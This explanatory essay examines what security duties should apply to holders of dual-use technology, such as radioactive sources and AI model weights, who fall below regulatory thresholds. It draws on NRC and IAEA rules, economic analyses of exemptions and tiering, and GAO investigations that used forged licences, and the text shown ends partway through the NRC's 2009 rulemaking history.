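# Security duties for holders of dual-use technology below regulatory thresholds

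## What is a regulatory threshold, and who is left below it?

Dual-use technology is material, equipment, software or knowledge that has legitimate uses but can also cause serious harm. Hospitals use radioactive caesium to treat blood before transfusion, but a thief could use it to contaminate a street. An AI model that is good at finding software flaws will help both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Governments regulate those who hold such technology. A holder is anyone who possesses or controls it, including developers, laboratories, vendors, contractors and hosts that store or run it for others.

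Most of these rules have a threshold, a level of quantity, computation or revenue above which a set of legal duties applies. A holder below that level is called a below-threshold holder. It is exempt from the full set of duties but may still have a few. The dispute is over what security it owes, and whether it should have to meet the standard that the law sets for a licensed holder.

### Why regulators draw lines

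*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The regulator compares a quantity with a fixed value, and those who exceed that value come under more scrutiny than those who do not. The report gives the example of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model, with a threshold value of 10^26.

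The quantity used to set a regulatory threshold is always a proxy for the danger. The harm a radioactive source could do in the wrong hands depends on its chemical form, its shielding, where it is and who steals it. Nobody can measure all of this in advance, but a technician can measure the source's activity in an afternoon, so regulators use activity as the measure. For AI, training compute is a rough proxy for capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that compute should serve as a filter and a trigger for closer scrutiny, not as an end in itself.

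The other reason is administrative burden. In the United States the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian radioactive material, and 40 states have taken over much of that work under agreements with it. In a proposed rule of May 2026, the NRC (2026) counted about 2,700 specific licences of its own and roughly 20,000 licensees under the states. Household smoke detectors usually contain a speck of radioactive americium, and an older NRC rule document put the number in use at more than 100 million. Even at several detectors to a home, licensing every household would multiply the caseload by a thousand or more, although the NRC says these devices mostly hold one microcurie or less.

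Bommasani and colleagues argue that obligations should be proportionate to risk and not so heavy that an organisation lacks the resources to comply. They give examples of thresholds from outside technology. American businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties in labour law. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets face extra supervision, and that threshold serves more to focus supervision on the few banks whose failure would cause widespread harm than to spare smaller banks.

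Bommasani and colleagues sort possible regulatory thresholds for AI into four groups, based on properties of the developer (such as head count), the cost of making the model, properties of the model itself, or its impact once people use it. Older laws use similar thresholds. Workplace-safety law partly exempts firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. The lead limit for children's products is 100 parts per million, whoever makes them. European platform law bases its threshold on impact, singling out services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The choice of measure determines who falls below the threshold, so one based on head count would leave out a tiny firm with a very dangerous product that a product-based threshold would cover.

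All regulatory thresholds are crude, since most risks vary continuously and a threshold divides them at a single point. The number chosen may also have been developed for another purpose. On 5 October 2026 the NRC published a rule that would change the quantities of radioactive material anyone may hold without a licence. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026), the new figures come from an existing table used to decide when a container needs a warning label. The NRC considers that table better matched to risk than the old one. But it is based on dose limits and assumptions about accidental exposure, and a table designed with theft in mind could have different figures.

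Thresholds also differ in when they can be measured. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model for dangerous abilities only once it exists, and can learn its impact only after release. A developer that discovers it is above the threshold only when the model is finished has already spent months holding something worth stealing. It also matters who does the measuring. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York law on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and as a result a great many reported nothing.

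### From a specific licence to no rule at all

"Below the threshold" covers several legal positions, which American rules on radioactive material show more clearly than most. According to the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, nobody may make, own, possess or use byproduct material (roughly, material that nuclear processes have made radioactive) without a licence or an exemption. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines two types of licence. A specific licence is issued to a named person who has applied for it. Under a general licence, the regulation itself authorises anyone who meets its conditions, with no application and no document issued to a particular person.

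A hospital that wants a blood irradiator needs a specific licence. The regulator examines the hospital's application and sets licence terms for that hospital. The source inside the irradiator is normally strong enough to fall into Category 1 or 2, the top classes of radioactive source, which have their own physical protection rules. American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the NRC proposed a new exemption from these rules for large components and for material in robust structures.

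The next example is a bottling-plant gauge that uses a small sealed source to check how full the bottles are. NRC's *General License Uses of Nuclear Materials* lists such gauges among the items people may hold under a general licence, along with self-luminous exit signs and static eliminators. The plant must follow the rules on labelling, instructions, storage and disposal, but no official examines its staff or premises before it gets the gauge. If the source is large enough, the plant may also have to register so that the regulator knows who has it and where. The registration threshold for americium-241 is one millicurie, a thousand times the amount in a typical smoke detector.

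Homeowners have not needed a licence for a smoke detector since 1969. The eCFR's *Gas and aerosol detectors containing byproduct material* exempts anyone who buys, owns or uses a detector, but the company that makes it or first puts it on the market must hold a specific licence. NRC's *Backgrounder on Smoke Detectors* explains that the product is safe enough to need no supervision in the home because the manufacturer has already had to prove it safe. The duty therefore falls on a few companies further up the supply chain, which the regulator can find.

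Some smoke detectors use a beam of light and contain nothing radioactive, so they are out of scope and the NRC has no authority over them. Owners of the two kinds of detector are in the same position in daily life, but the law treats them differently. A regulator can narrow an exemption it has granted, but it may need a new statute to regulate something that is out of scope.

In May 2026 the NRC proposed adding a "standard general licence" between the general and the specific licence. It would cover portable gauges, more kinds of fixed gauge, some diagnostic medicine, analytical instruments and certain laboratory tests. Holders would register, pay a fee and certify that they understand the conditions. Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that fees would be lower than for a specific licence, that inspections would be comparable, and that holders would have to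 keep their stock below the amount that requires a specific licence. At the start of September 2026, the final version was due on 31 March 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

### Security is not safety, and neither is permission

A licence usually covers permission to operate, safety and security together. Permission to operate determines whether a holder may have the technology and use it. Safety is protection against accidents and the hazards of ordinary use, such as leaks, overdoses and machine failures. Security is protection against theft and deliberate misuse, whether by outsiders or the holder's own staff.

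An argument about safety is easily mistaken for one about theft. The NRC lets untrained people use a generally licensed gauge because its design has radiation safety built in. That is a good reason to skip the check on training, but it has little bearing on theft, since a gauge that is safe to stand beside may also be easy to carry away.

Regulators handle permission, safety and security separately. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline lists separate rulemakings for materials licensing, radiation protection and the physical protection of Category 1 and 2 quantities, each with its own expected date. One change in the May 2026 proposal would remove the federal physical-protection requirements for some holders while leaving their permission unchanged and keeping them under state oversight. It applies to small holdings of processed or enriched nuclear material, of a grade the NRC classes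 as of low strategic significance, in states that do their own licensing. The NRC argues that forty years of experience show the material is adequately secured under the states. That may well be true, but the federal requirement was in force alongside state oversight, so the record cannot show how well the states would secure the material alone.

The separation is even sharper with AI. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. A developer could have every permission it needs and a model that behaves impeccably with customers, and still lose the weights to an intruder or a departing employee. The developer may never notice, because copying the weights leaves the original in place, whereas a stolen radioactive source is missing from storage. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may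 download, there is no theft left to prevent, so any duty to secure the weights applies only before release.

### Five kinds of below-threshold holder

Holders end up below a line for different reasons, and a duty that suits one can be pointless for another.

The simplest case is the holder of a small amount, such as a household with two smoke detectors that contain americium. The threshold works as intended here, because there is very little to steal. This reasoning assumes that harm grows with quantity, which holds well enough for americium but poorly for information, because one copy of a file is as useful to a thief as a thousand.

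Aggregation means counting several small holdings together as one large one, whether they belong to one holder or are stolen by one thief from several holders. Some rules address the first case. Old luminous products painted with radium come under a general licence on condition that no more than 100 are in one place at one time, and the NRC's *Exemptions From Licensing, General Licenses, and Distribution of Byproduct Material* (2007) dealt with the bundling of exempt quantities. The second case is harder to address because no single holder can see the total.

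A holder just below a threshold barely differs from one just above it. A firm with ten employees is partially exempt from keeping injury logs, but loses that exemption if it hires an eleventh. Some holders are below a threshold by chance and others stay there deliberately, which can be legitimate. For example, the proposed standard general licence would require a business to keep its stock below the limit, and lower fees would give it a reason to do so.

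Intermediaries are the vendors, carriers, hosts and contractors that handle the technology on its way to or from somebody else. The NRC's *Rules of General Applicability to Domestic Licensing of Byproduct Material* (2023) has separate exemptions for carriers and for people working under certain government contracts. For smoke detectors, by contrast, the intermediary needs a license and the end user does not. A rule tied to making or owning a technology can miss intermediaries altogether. For example, a cloud company that stores a customer's model holds the weights without having trained anything, so it has no training compute to compare with a threshold.

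Last, some holders are exempt because of their status or revenue, even though they may have exactly what a licensed holder has. The NRC's rule of October 2026 would give Energy Department contractors a blanket exemption for certain training away from federal sites, which until now has required case-by-case approval. The National Law Review notes that it is unclear how anyone will check that contractors meet the criteria, since they will not need prior approval. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues advise against thresholds based on company size. They cite DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer whose models had great influence, and observe that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could also be considered small by head count in 2025. Such thresholds would also cover large, established companies that were only experimenting with AI.

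One holder can belong to several categories at once. For example, a contractor with modest revenue that stores small quantities for a dozen clients could be an intermediary, a revenue-exempt holder and a case of aggregation.

### Four possible answers

Take the bottling plant again, with its one gauge, and ask what it should have to do against theft.

The plant might have no duty to secure its gauge. The law would then rely on the plant's own interest in not losing expensive equipment, and on any duties the manufacturer has. This approach costs nothing to administer and is easily the best one for smoke detectors. Its weakness is that a stolen gauge could harm other people, but the plant would lose only the price of the gauge.

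A baseline duty is a set of minimum requirements that every holder must meet, whatever its size. For the plant, these could be a lock, a record of where the gauge is, and a telephone call if it goes missing. The list has to be short because even the smallest holder must be able to meet it, and for the same reason it will not stop a determined thief.

Under tiered duties, security requirements rise in steps with the assessed danger of what someone holds. The plant would do little, a firm with a stronger source would do more, and the hospital would do the most. The duties therefore depend on how danger is assessed. If the assessment is based on the item, two holders of the same item owe the same security regardless of their revenues. Each step is also a threshold, with holders just below it.

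An equivalent standard would put the same security requirements on below-threshold holders as on licensed ones, so the plant would guard its gauge as the hospital guards its irradiator. Its advantage is that thieves would not find an easier target among the smaller holders. The standard would be absurd for a single gauge, but much less so for a small company that holds a copy of exactly what a large one must protect. Such a company may not be able to afford the security, however, and may then give up the work or take it elsewhere. Displacement is the movement of regulated activity to places, sizes, methods or actors that the rule does not reach, and it can leave the technology with people who guard it less well than the small company did.

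## When should a smaller holder meet the same standard as a licensed one?

The case for an equivalent standard is at its best where a below-threshold holder has something just as dangerous as a licensed holder has. Call it the equal-harm argument:

1. The security a holder owes should depend on the harm a theft from it could do.
2. Some below-threshold holders have things that could do as much harm as the things licensed holders have.
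3. Thieves choose the least protected holder.
4. So these below-threshold holders need the same protection as licensed ones.

Most of this survives scrutiny, though it covers fewer holders than it seems to, and it does not quite lead to identical rules.

### Testing the equal-harm argument

A small firm will object that security should also depend on what a holder can afford. The usual reply is that a theft harms outsiders just as badly when the firm has little revenue. In *Does Size Matter?* (2004), an economic analysis of small-business exemptions, the law professor Bradford accepts that the government should regulate a firm, even if the firm then closes, when the benefit exceeds all the costs. Those costs include the lost value of the firm's output. A small laboratory doing valuable research therefore has a good argument against a rule that would close it, but a large laboratory doing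 equally valuable research could make the same argument.

Small holders may also be a greater worry than large ones, because the threat of a fine or a lawsuit does less to make them careful. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, notes that small firms tend to have less reputation to lose and to be judgment-proof, meaning that they own too little to pay for the damage they cause. This is a standard justification for regulation, and Kaplow finds it ironic that the firms it fits best are often exempt.

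When a holder below the threshold has something as dangerous as what a licensed holder has, it is usually because the threshold measures something other than the item, such as revenue, head count or cost. Bommasani and colleagues advise regulators to match the measure to the purpose. A revenue exemption may suit a law meant to help start-ups, but a law meant to prevent misuse of dual-use abilities should classify AI models by their results on tests of those abilities.

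Cost measures also depend on the accounting. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that served as its teacher. A developer that counts costs this way can fall below a cost threshold while holding a model that was expensive to make, though testing would still be needed to show whether the model is dangerous.

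The premise that thieves choose the least protected holder comes from models more than from observation. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* uses a game in which a defender divides its resources among possible targets and an attacker then picks the target with the highest payoff. Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security*, assume that attackers will observe defences and react to them, and look for the investments that minimise the greatest expected damage. The payoff to attackers in these models depends on what a target holds as well as how well it is protected, so the least protected holder offers the best payoff only when the holders have similar things.

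Real thieves also have to know who holds what. A little-known firm may be safe for years because nobody has thought of robbing it, although one conference talk could change that. An employee who steals from an employer has probably not compared it with other firms. If thieves compare targets less carefully than this argument assumes, there is still a case for protecting a small holder, but it rests only on the harm a theft could cause.

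The conclusion is the weakest step, because "the same protection" could mean the same measures or the same remaining risk. A laboratory with three staff and one server may need far fewer measures than a company with thousands of employees to reduce the chance of theft to the same level. Equal harm is a reason to want equal risk, but requiring identical measures could leave the two with very different risks.

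Two holders of the same item need not be held to the same level of risk. *Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States* (Cromwell and Drozd, 2008) proposes dividing American emergency-preparedness money so that the marginal expected loss is equal across all targets. Roughly, money should move between targets until moving another dollar would no longer reduce the total loss. If a small holder has to pay much more than a large one for the same reduction in risk, this criterion leaves the small holder at greater risk. The regulator must then decide whether to accept that risk or bar the small holder from having the item.

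### When a duty is worth its cost

A security duty is worth imposing when the resulting fall in the probability of theft (Δp), multiplied by the harm a theft would do (H), exceeds the cost of the duty (C), or Δp × H > C.

Suppose a theft would do $10 million of harm, and a security duty would cut its yearly probability from 5% to 1%. The duty would prevent an expected $400,000 of harm a year, so it is worth imposing if it costs $100,000 a year. If the theft would do only $1 million of harm, the same duty would prevent an expected $40,000 a year and would not be worth the cost. The cost should include the holder's spending, the regulator's enforcement spending, and the value of any work the duty stops.

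Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from stealing a dangerous biological design or an advanced AI model, but the rule can still show how much harm would justify the duty. If the duty costs $100,000 and lowers the chance of theft by four percentage points, it is justified when a theft would do more than $2.5 million of harm. A regulator may be quite sure that the harm exceeds that figure without knowing whether it is ten or a thousand times greater.

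The fall in probability must be measured for the public, not just for the individual holder. If a new lock leads a thief to rob the firm next door instead, it protects the firm that installed it without making the public safer. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, distinguishes spending on individual sites from spending on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations. Catching thieves protects every holder, so the benefit of a duty on small holders must also be compared with the benefit of spending the same money on policing.

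### Why economists favour tiers

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. A firm has to find the rule, work out what it requires, write the procedures and train the staff, which takes about as long with one gauge as with fifty. Bradford therefore models the cost of regulation as a fixed sum plus an amount that rises with size. The benefit has no fixed part in this model, since a minimum-wage law does nothing for a business with no employees and a pollution filter catches nothing at a closed factory.

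If cost and benefit both rise linearly with size, a regulator should exempt every holder smaller than FC/(β − α), where FC is the fixed cost, β is the benefit per unit of size and α is the variable cost per unit. For example, if a security rule has a fixed cost of $50,000 a year, a variable cost of $100 per item and a benefit of $600 per item, the cut-off is 50,000/(600 − 100), or 100 items. A firm with 40 items would spend $54,000 to prevent $24,000 of harm.

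The law professor Richard Pierce has argued against exempting small businesses from regulation because they cause a disproportionate share of the harm it is meant to prevent. Bradford replies that an exemption is still justified even if Pierce is right. The benefit of regulating a business may rise steeply with its size at first, but it starts at zero, while the cost starts at a fixed amount. Below some size, regulation must therefore cost more than it is worth.

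Tiered rules offer options between full regulation and none. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, show that when compliance costs larger firms less relative to their size, tiered rules can be Pareto-superior to uniform ones, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses. Their model assumes that the regulator reduces harm with taxes and that firms differ in their access to a scarce factor such as managerial talent. Kaplow points out that the model also assumes the government can observe each firm's type, which real regulators often cannot do. Bradford adds that each tier has its own fixed costs, so even the lightest tier will be too burdensome for some firms.

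Studies seem to disagree about whether regulation costs smaller firms proportionately more. Bradford cites an estimate by Crain and Hopkins that American firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2024) uses data for 2002–2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance tasks. That share peaked at around 500 employees, where it was about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest.

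The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Trebbi and colleagues measured what firms paid under rules that already exempted many small ones, and they attribute the hump to those exemptions together with fixed costs. Their figures do not show what the smallest firms would pay without the exemptions. The survey by Douglas and Land Pejoska, *Regulation and small business*, comes closer to answering that question. It concludes that rules burden small businesses more, relative to their size, when the same requirements apply to everyone.

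Exemptions have costs too. The regulator must enforce the threshold as well as the rule, firms must find out whether they fall below it, and some will stay small to remain exempt. Bradford subtracts these costs from the gain, which lowers the size at which an exemption makes sense and may leave no exemption worth having. Kaplow finds that the best policy can be to exempt no one, however high compliance costs are. When a firm shrinks to qualify for an exemption, it produces less but does more harm per unit, so the public may gain or lose.

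### Three ways harm can depend on quantity

The economic case for lighter duties on smaller holders assumes that they can do only a small amount of harm. That is true for some technology. For the rest, the same reasoning can lead to security requirements that are too weak.

The harm from an ordinary radioactive source or a tank of toxic gas grows with the amount held. Bradford's model fits these cases well, and the bottling plant should do less than the hospital. A regulator can set the tiers by quantity and exempt the smallest holders.

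Other materials are nearly harmless in small amounts but become dangerous when combined. If 20 firms each have a 5% yearly chance of theft, and a thief needs the stock of five to do serious harm, the chance of five or more thefts in a year is about 0.26%, assuming the thefts are independent. This greatly understates the risk, because a thief who needs five lots will keep stealing after the first. The risk calls for prompt reporting of thefts and a regulator who compares the reports, so that later targets hear about the earlier thefts. A baseline duty can require such reporting from every firm. Guarding each small stock as if it were the whole amount would cost much more, even though no single theft creates the danger.

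The third possibility is something a thief can copy, such as model weights or a file containing a dangerous design. A single theft gives the thief all of it. In Bradford's terms, the benefit of protection no longer starts at zero and is the same for a firm with five employees as for one with five thousand. The cost is usually lower at the smaller firm. His reply to Pierce fails here, since there may be no size at which the cost exceeds the benefit.

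Bradford's wider approach still applies, because he says a regulator should normally measure size by whichever feature makes regulation more beneficial as it increases. For a file, that feature is how dangerous the contents are, and head count and revenue are poor substitutes. Kaplow's consolation about firms that shrink to escape a rule also does not apply here, because a firm that halves its staff still has the whole file.

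### Twenty-one holders of the same file

In this hypothetical example, one licensed holder has a 1% chance of theft each year, and twenty smaller holders of the same file each have a 5% chance. The risks are independent, so a theft from one holder doesn't change the chance of a theft from another.

The chance that nobody loses the file is 0.99 × 0.95²⁰, or about 35.5%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore about 64.5%. The same method gives the results of various changes:

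| Change | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| None | 64.5% |
| Licensed holder cut from 1% to 0.1% | 64.2% |
| All 20 smaller holders cut from 5% to 2.5% | 40.3% |
| 19 of the 20 cut to 1%, one left at 5% | 22.3% |
| 16 of the 20 give up the file, four stay at 5% | 19.4% |
| All 20 smaller holders cut to 1% | 19.0% |

Making the licensed holder ten times safer barely reduces the total risk. Even perfect security there would leave the total chance of a theft above 64%, because nearly all the risk comes from the smaller holders. If a theft would do $100 million of harm, the improvement at the licensed holder is worth about $320,000 a year. Bringing all the smaller holders down to a 1% risk is worth about $45 million a year, or roughly $2.3 million each. In this example, applying an equivalent standard to the smaller holders would pass a cost-benefit test at almost any plausible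 price for a small firm's security.

A cheaper duty that halves the risk at smaller holders, from 5% to 2.5%, still achieves more than half of the improvement that the licensed standard would. This is a fair argument for starting with a baseline duty, particularly if going from 2.5% to 1% is the expensive step.

Improving security at only some of the 20 holders reduces the total risk of theft less than proportionally. Improving the first holder reduces it by only about 1.5 percentage points, because the other 19 copies remain easy to steal, while improving the last reduces it by about 3.3 points. A regulator who considered the holders one at a time might decide that no single improvement was worth the money, even though improving all of them plainly was.

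Reducing the number of copies lowers the risk about as much as guarding them. If 16 smaller holders gave up the file, the risk would fall nearly as far as if all 20 met the licensed standard. Similarly, in Kaplow's model, a regulation can help merely by driving out firms that do more harm than good. Bradford describes a milder case in which five small firms merge because they can comply more cheaply together. Holders of a file could get rid of their own copies without merging by sharing one on a well-protected host, though the host would then have more users to watch.

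The table's figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If all the smaller holders ran the same faulty software, so that a thief who could rob one could rob them all, the starting risk would be about 6% instead of 64.5%. If thieves choose their targets, however, the table may understate the risk. Tighter security at the licensed holder would send some thieves to the smaller ones, raising their risk above 5% and making the second row too optimistic. The one holder left at 5% in the fourth row would also attract more than its share of attempts.

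The equivalent standard does not make the file safe either. At 19% a year, the chance of at least one theft over five years is about 65%, the same as the unprotected group's chance over one year. With this many copies, the standard mainly delays theft. That delay helps a lot if the file will soon be out of date or if defences against its misuse are on the way, but much less if the contents will be as dangerous in twenty years as they are now.

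### When the smaller holders have something less dangerous

Now suppose the 20 smaller holders share a different file, whose theft would do 10 units of harm, compared with 100 for the licensed holder's file. If the harms add up, the licensed holder contributes an expected loss of 1 unit a year. The smaller holders together contribute about 6.4 units, because the chance that at least one of them loses the file is still about 64%.

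Bringing all 20 smaller holders down to 1% would save about 4.6 units a year, while making the licensed holder ten times safer would save 0.9. But each smaller holder's improvement would save only about 0.23 units, a quarter of what the licensed holder's would save. If every improvement cost the same, the licensed holder should come first.

The answer depends on how much harm a smaller holder's file could do compared with the licensed holder's. If improving security costs the same for each holder, the smaller holders deserve priority only if their file could do more than about 40% as much harm. Below about 2%, improving security at all 20 smaller holders would prevent less harm than improving it at the one licensed holder, so there is little reason to require the same standard. These figures support tiered duties based on how dangerous the item is and how many copies exist.

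The case for tiered security standards is stronger if thieves choose their targets strategically. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* describes a game in which a defender may try to deflect attacks towards less important targets. This makes sense when a thief who gives up on the licensed holder can only steal something much less harmful elsewhere. If every holder has the same file, deflecting the thief to a smaller holder doesn't reduce the harm the stolen file could do.

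However, a lower standard is justified only if the smaller holder's technology would remain less dangerous after a theft. A thief can keep developing a stolen AI model, unlike a stolen gauge. Casper and colleagues note that modest further development can substantially change what a highly capable model can do. The harm figure for a smaller holder's model should therefore reflect what a thief could turn the model into, which may put it in a higher tier than tests of the current model would suggest.

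## How do nuclear rules treat small quantities, and why did a plan to tighten them fail?

Nuclear regulators grade security on two scales, one for fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that could go into a nuclear weapon) and one for radioactive sources, which cannot cause a nuclear explosion but can injure people and contaminate buildings. Holders of small quantities have lighter duties on both scales. In the United States, attempts to add duties for sources just below the main security threshold have twice ended in a split vote.

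### Fissile material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes its recommendations on protecting fissile material in a document known as INFCIRC/225, whose fifth revision dates from 2011. It has three categories, which depend on the element, the mass and, for uranium, the enrichment. Enrichment is the share of the uranium that is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For material that has not been in a reactor, the main categories are as follows, with uranium measured by its uranium-235 content:

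| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 10–20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The scale depends more on how useful the material would be to a bomb-maker than on its weight. Sixteen grams of plutonium and ten kilograms of uranium-235 in ordinary reactor fuel are both Category III, because the fuel would need much more enrichment before anyone could make a weapon from it.

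The IAEA recommends that holders keep Category III material in an area with controlled access, Category II material inside a more secure protected area, and Category I material in an inner area within the protected area. Below Category III it recommends only "prudent management practice". The IAEA therefore expects a laboratory with ten grams of plutonium to take some care but lists no measures, leaving the laboratory and its national regulator to decide what is prudent.

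American rules have three matching classes. The top class is a "formula quantity", followed by material of moderate and of low strategic significance. Section 73.67 of the federal regulations covers the lower two. A holder of low-significance material must keep it in a controlled access area, be able to detect intruders, arrange for a watchman or an outside force to respond, and have procedures for dealing with a theft. A holder of moderate-significance material must also store it in a vault-type room or approved cabinet, screen staff, issue badges, and randomly search departing packages and vehicles. Section 73.67 does not apply below 15 grams of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, though the holder still needs a licence.

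The top class gets its name from a formula for adding different materials together. The holder adds the grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium to 2.5 times the combined grams of plutonium and uranium-233, another fissile isotope. A site with 2 kg of uranium-235 and 1.2 kg of plutonium would not have a top-class amount of either material alone. But the formula gives 2 + (2.5 × 1.2) = 5 kg, which is exactly a formula quantity, so the site must meet the strictest security requirements.

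### Radioactive sources

The IAEA sorts radioactive sources into five categories by how badly they could hurt someone who handled them without protection, with Category 1 the most dangerous. Category 3 starts at the smallest amount that could cause permanent injury, Category 2 at ten times that amount, and Category 1 at a thousand times, according to *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Sources in Categories 4 and 5 are unlikely to injure anyone permanently.

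The amounts differ between radioactive materials. The Category 3 column here comes from a table in NRC's *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability*, the text of a 2022 draft rule, and the other two columns are calculated from the multiples. The unit is the terabecquerel (TBq), which is a trillion radioactive decays per second, or about 27 curies in the older American unit.

| Material | Category 3 starts at | Category 2 starts at | Category 1 starts at |
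|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | 0.1 TBq | 1 TBq | 100 TBq |
| Cobalt-60 | 0.03 TBq | 0.3 TBq | 30 TBq |
| Iridium-192 | 0.08 TBq | 0.8 TBq | 80 TBq |
| Americium-241 | 0.06 TBq | 0.6 TBq | 60 TBq |

For americium, 0.06 TBq is about 1.6 curies, or roughly what 1.6 million household smoke detectors contain.

In the United States, the main security duties start at Category 2. They are in Part 37 of the NRC's regulations, which the agency adopted in March 2013 to replace orders it issued after the September 2001 attacks. According to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 37*, the thresholds come from an IAEA code of conduct. A holder must run a background investigation, including fingerprinting and an FBI criminal records check, on anyone who can reach the material without an escort. It must also train its staff in security, plan with the local police, and be able to detect and respond to an unauthorised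 removal at any time. Before selling such material, a vendor must confirm with the regulator that the buyer's licence is real.

A national registry also tracks each Category 1 and 2 source from manufacture or import to disposal. NRC's *Summary of Background Information that Informed the Category 3 Re-Evaluation and Analysis* reports a 2017 total of over 77,000 sources held by about 1,400 licensees. Holders report each transaction by the end of the next business day and reconcile their stock every January.

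Just below the Category 2 threshold, nearly all of these requirements stop applying. Under the general radiation rules, a specific licensee with a Category 3 source must still secure stored material against unauthorised removal. A locked storeroom may satisfy this baseline duty. The licensee needs no FBI checks and no plan with the police, and the national registry does not list its source.

### When two small sources count as a large one

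A hospital can have several sources that are each below Category 2 but together need more protection. Part 37 deals with this through a sum of ratios. The holder divides the amount of each material by its Category 2 threshold and adds the results. If the total is 1 or more, Part 37 applies.

Suppose the hospital keeps 0.5 TBq of caesium-137 and 0.2 TBq of cobalt-60 in one locked room. The caesium is at half its threshold and the cobalt at two-thirds of its own:

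0.5/1 + 0.2/0.3 = 0.50 + 0.67 = 1.17

The total is above 1, so the hospital owes the full Part 37 duties even though neither source would trigger them alone.

The rule adds sources together only if someone could reach them by breaching a single physical barrier. If the hospital moves the cobalt to a separate locked room, an intruder who breaks one lock gets only one of the sources. The ratios are then 0.50 and 0.67, both below 1, so Part 37 does not apply in either room. The hospital still has the same material. One room contains five times the Category 3 threshold, the amount that could permanently injure someone, and the other contains nearly seven times the threshold for its source.

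Counting sources in separately locked rooms separately makes sense against a burglar, who needs more time and makes more noise with each extra lock, but less sense against an employee with keys to both rooms. Splitting the sources also releases the hospital from having to investigate that employee's background. The test covers only the holder's own premises, so two vendors can each sell a Category 3 source to the same buyer without adding up the total, because neither has to know about the other's sale. GAO has tested that weakness repeatedly.

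### Fictitious firms and forged licences

In 2007 GAO investigators invented a company and obtained an NRC licence for it to hold radioactive material. They then altered the licence and placed orders that together would have reached a Category 3 quantity, though they never took delivery. The NRC responded by tightening its checks on new applicants. It also considered making the paper licence harder to forge, but a working group concluded that the effort would outweigh the benefit, partly because it expected an online verification system, then in development, to make forged licences useless. When that system opened in 2013, sellers had to check licences with it or with the regulator only for Category 1 and 2 quantities, so a forged licence could still be used to buy a Category 3 quantity.

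GAO carried out its next investigation in 2015 and published it in July 2016. It set up three fictitious firms and rented premises so that they would look genuine when officials visited. One firm applied to an NRC regional office and the other two to states that do their own licensing. Two applications failed, but the third succeeded because a state reviewer did not follow the procedures for catching such applicants. GAO used the genuine licence to order one Category 3 source and an altered copy to order another. Together the sources would have made a Category 2 quantity, but GAO again did not take delivery.

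Three applications are too few to give a success rate, but the NRC could fairly say that the new checks had worked where officials used them. The order placed with the altered licence was harder to excuse, because the licensing office could not have stopped it by being more careful.

In its third test, reported in 2022, GAO bypassed the licensing office. Investigators forged licences for shell companies and sent copies to two American vendors of Category 3 material. Both vendors accepted the forgeries, took payment and shipped the material. The investigators refused each package on delivery, and the shipper returned it. GAO concluded that a buyer might be able to collect a Category 2 quantity this way by ordering from several vendors. That would depend on the size of each purchase, because Category 3 covers a tenfold range and two small purchases would not be enough.

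Neither vendor broke a rule by accepting the forged licence, because the rules for Category 3 let sellers choose among several ways of checking a customer, one of which was to obtain a copy of the customer's licence. During the same investigation, a foreign vendor did more than American rules required and contacted the state that had supposedly issued the licence. The state spotted the forgery and called the FBI, which contacted GAO, and the investigators abandoned the purchase. The extra check caught the same kind of forgery that had fooled two other sellers, though one case is not much evidence.

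These investigations show that fraud was possible, but they provide little evidence of how often anyone attempts it. GAO's staff also knew the licensing system better than most criminals would.

### From a tied vote in 2009 to a draft rule in 2022

The NRC had already tried once to tighten its rules for Category 3 sources. In 2008, after the first investigation, its staff proposed adding these sources, and some from Category 4, to the national registry. In January 2009 the staff asked for a year's delay to see how the new registry performed. The commissioners, who run the agency and vote on its rules, refused the delay. In June the staff proposed adding only Category 3, and the commissioners split two to two. Some of them wrote that any expansion should wait for an assessment of how vulnerable the sources were.

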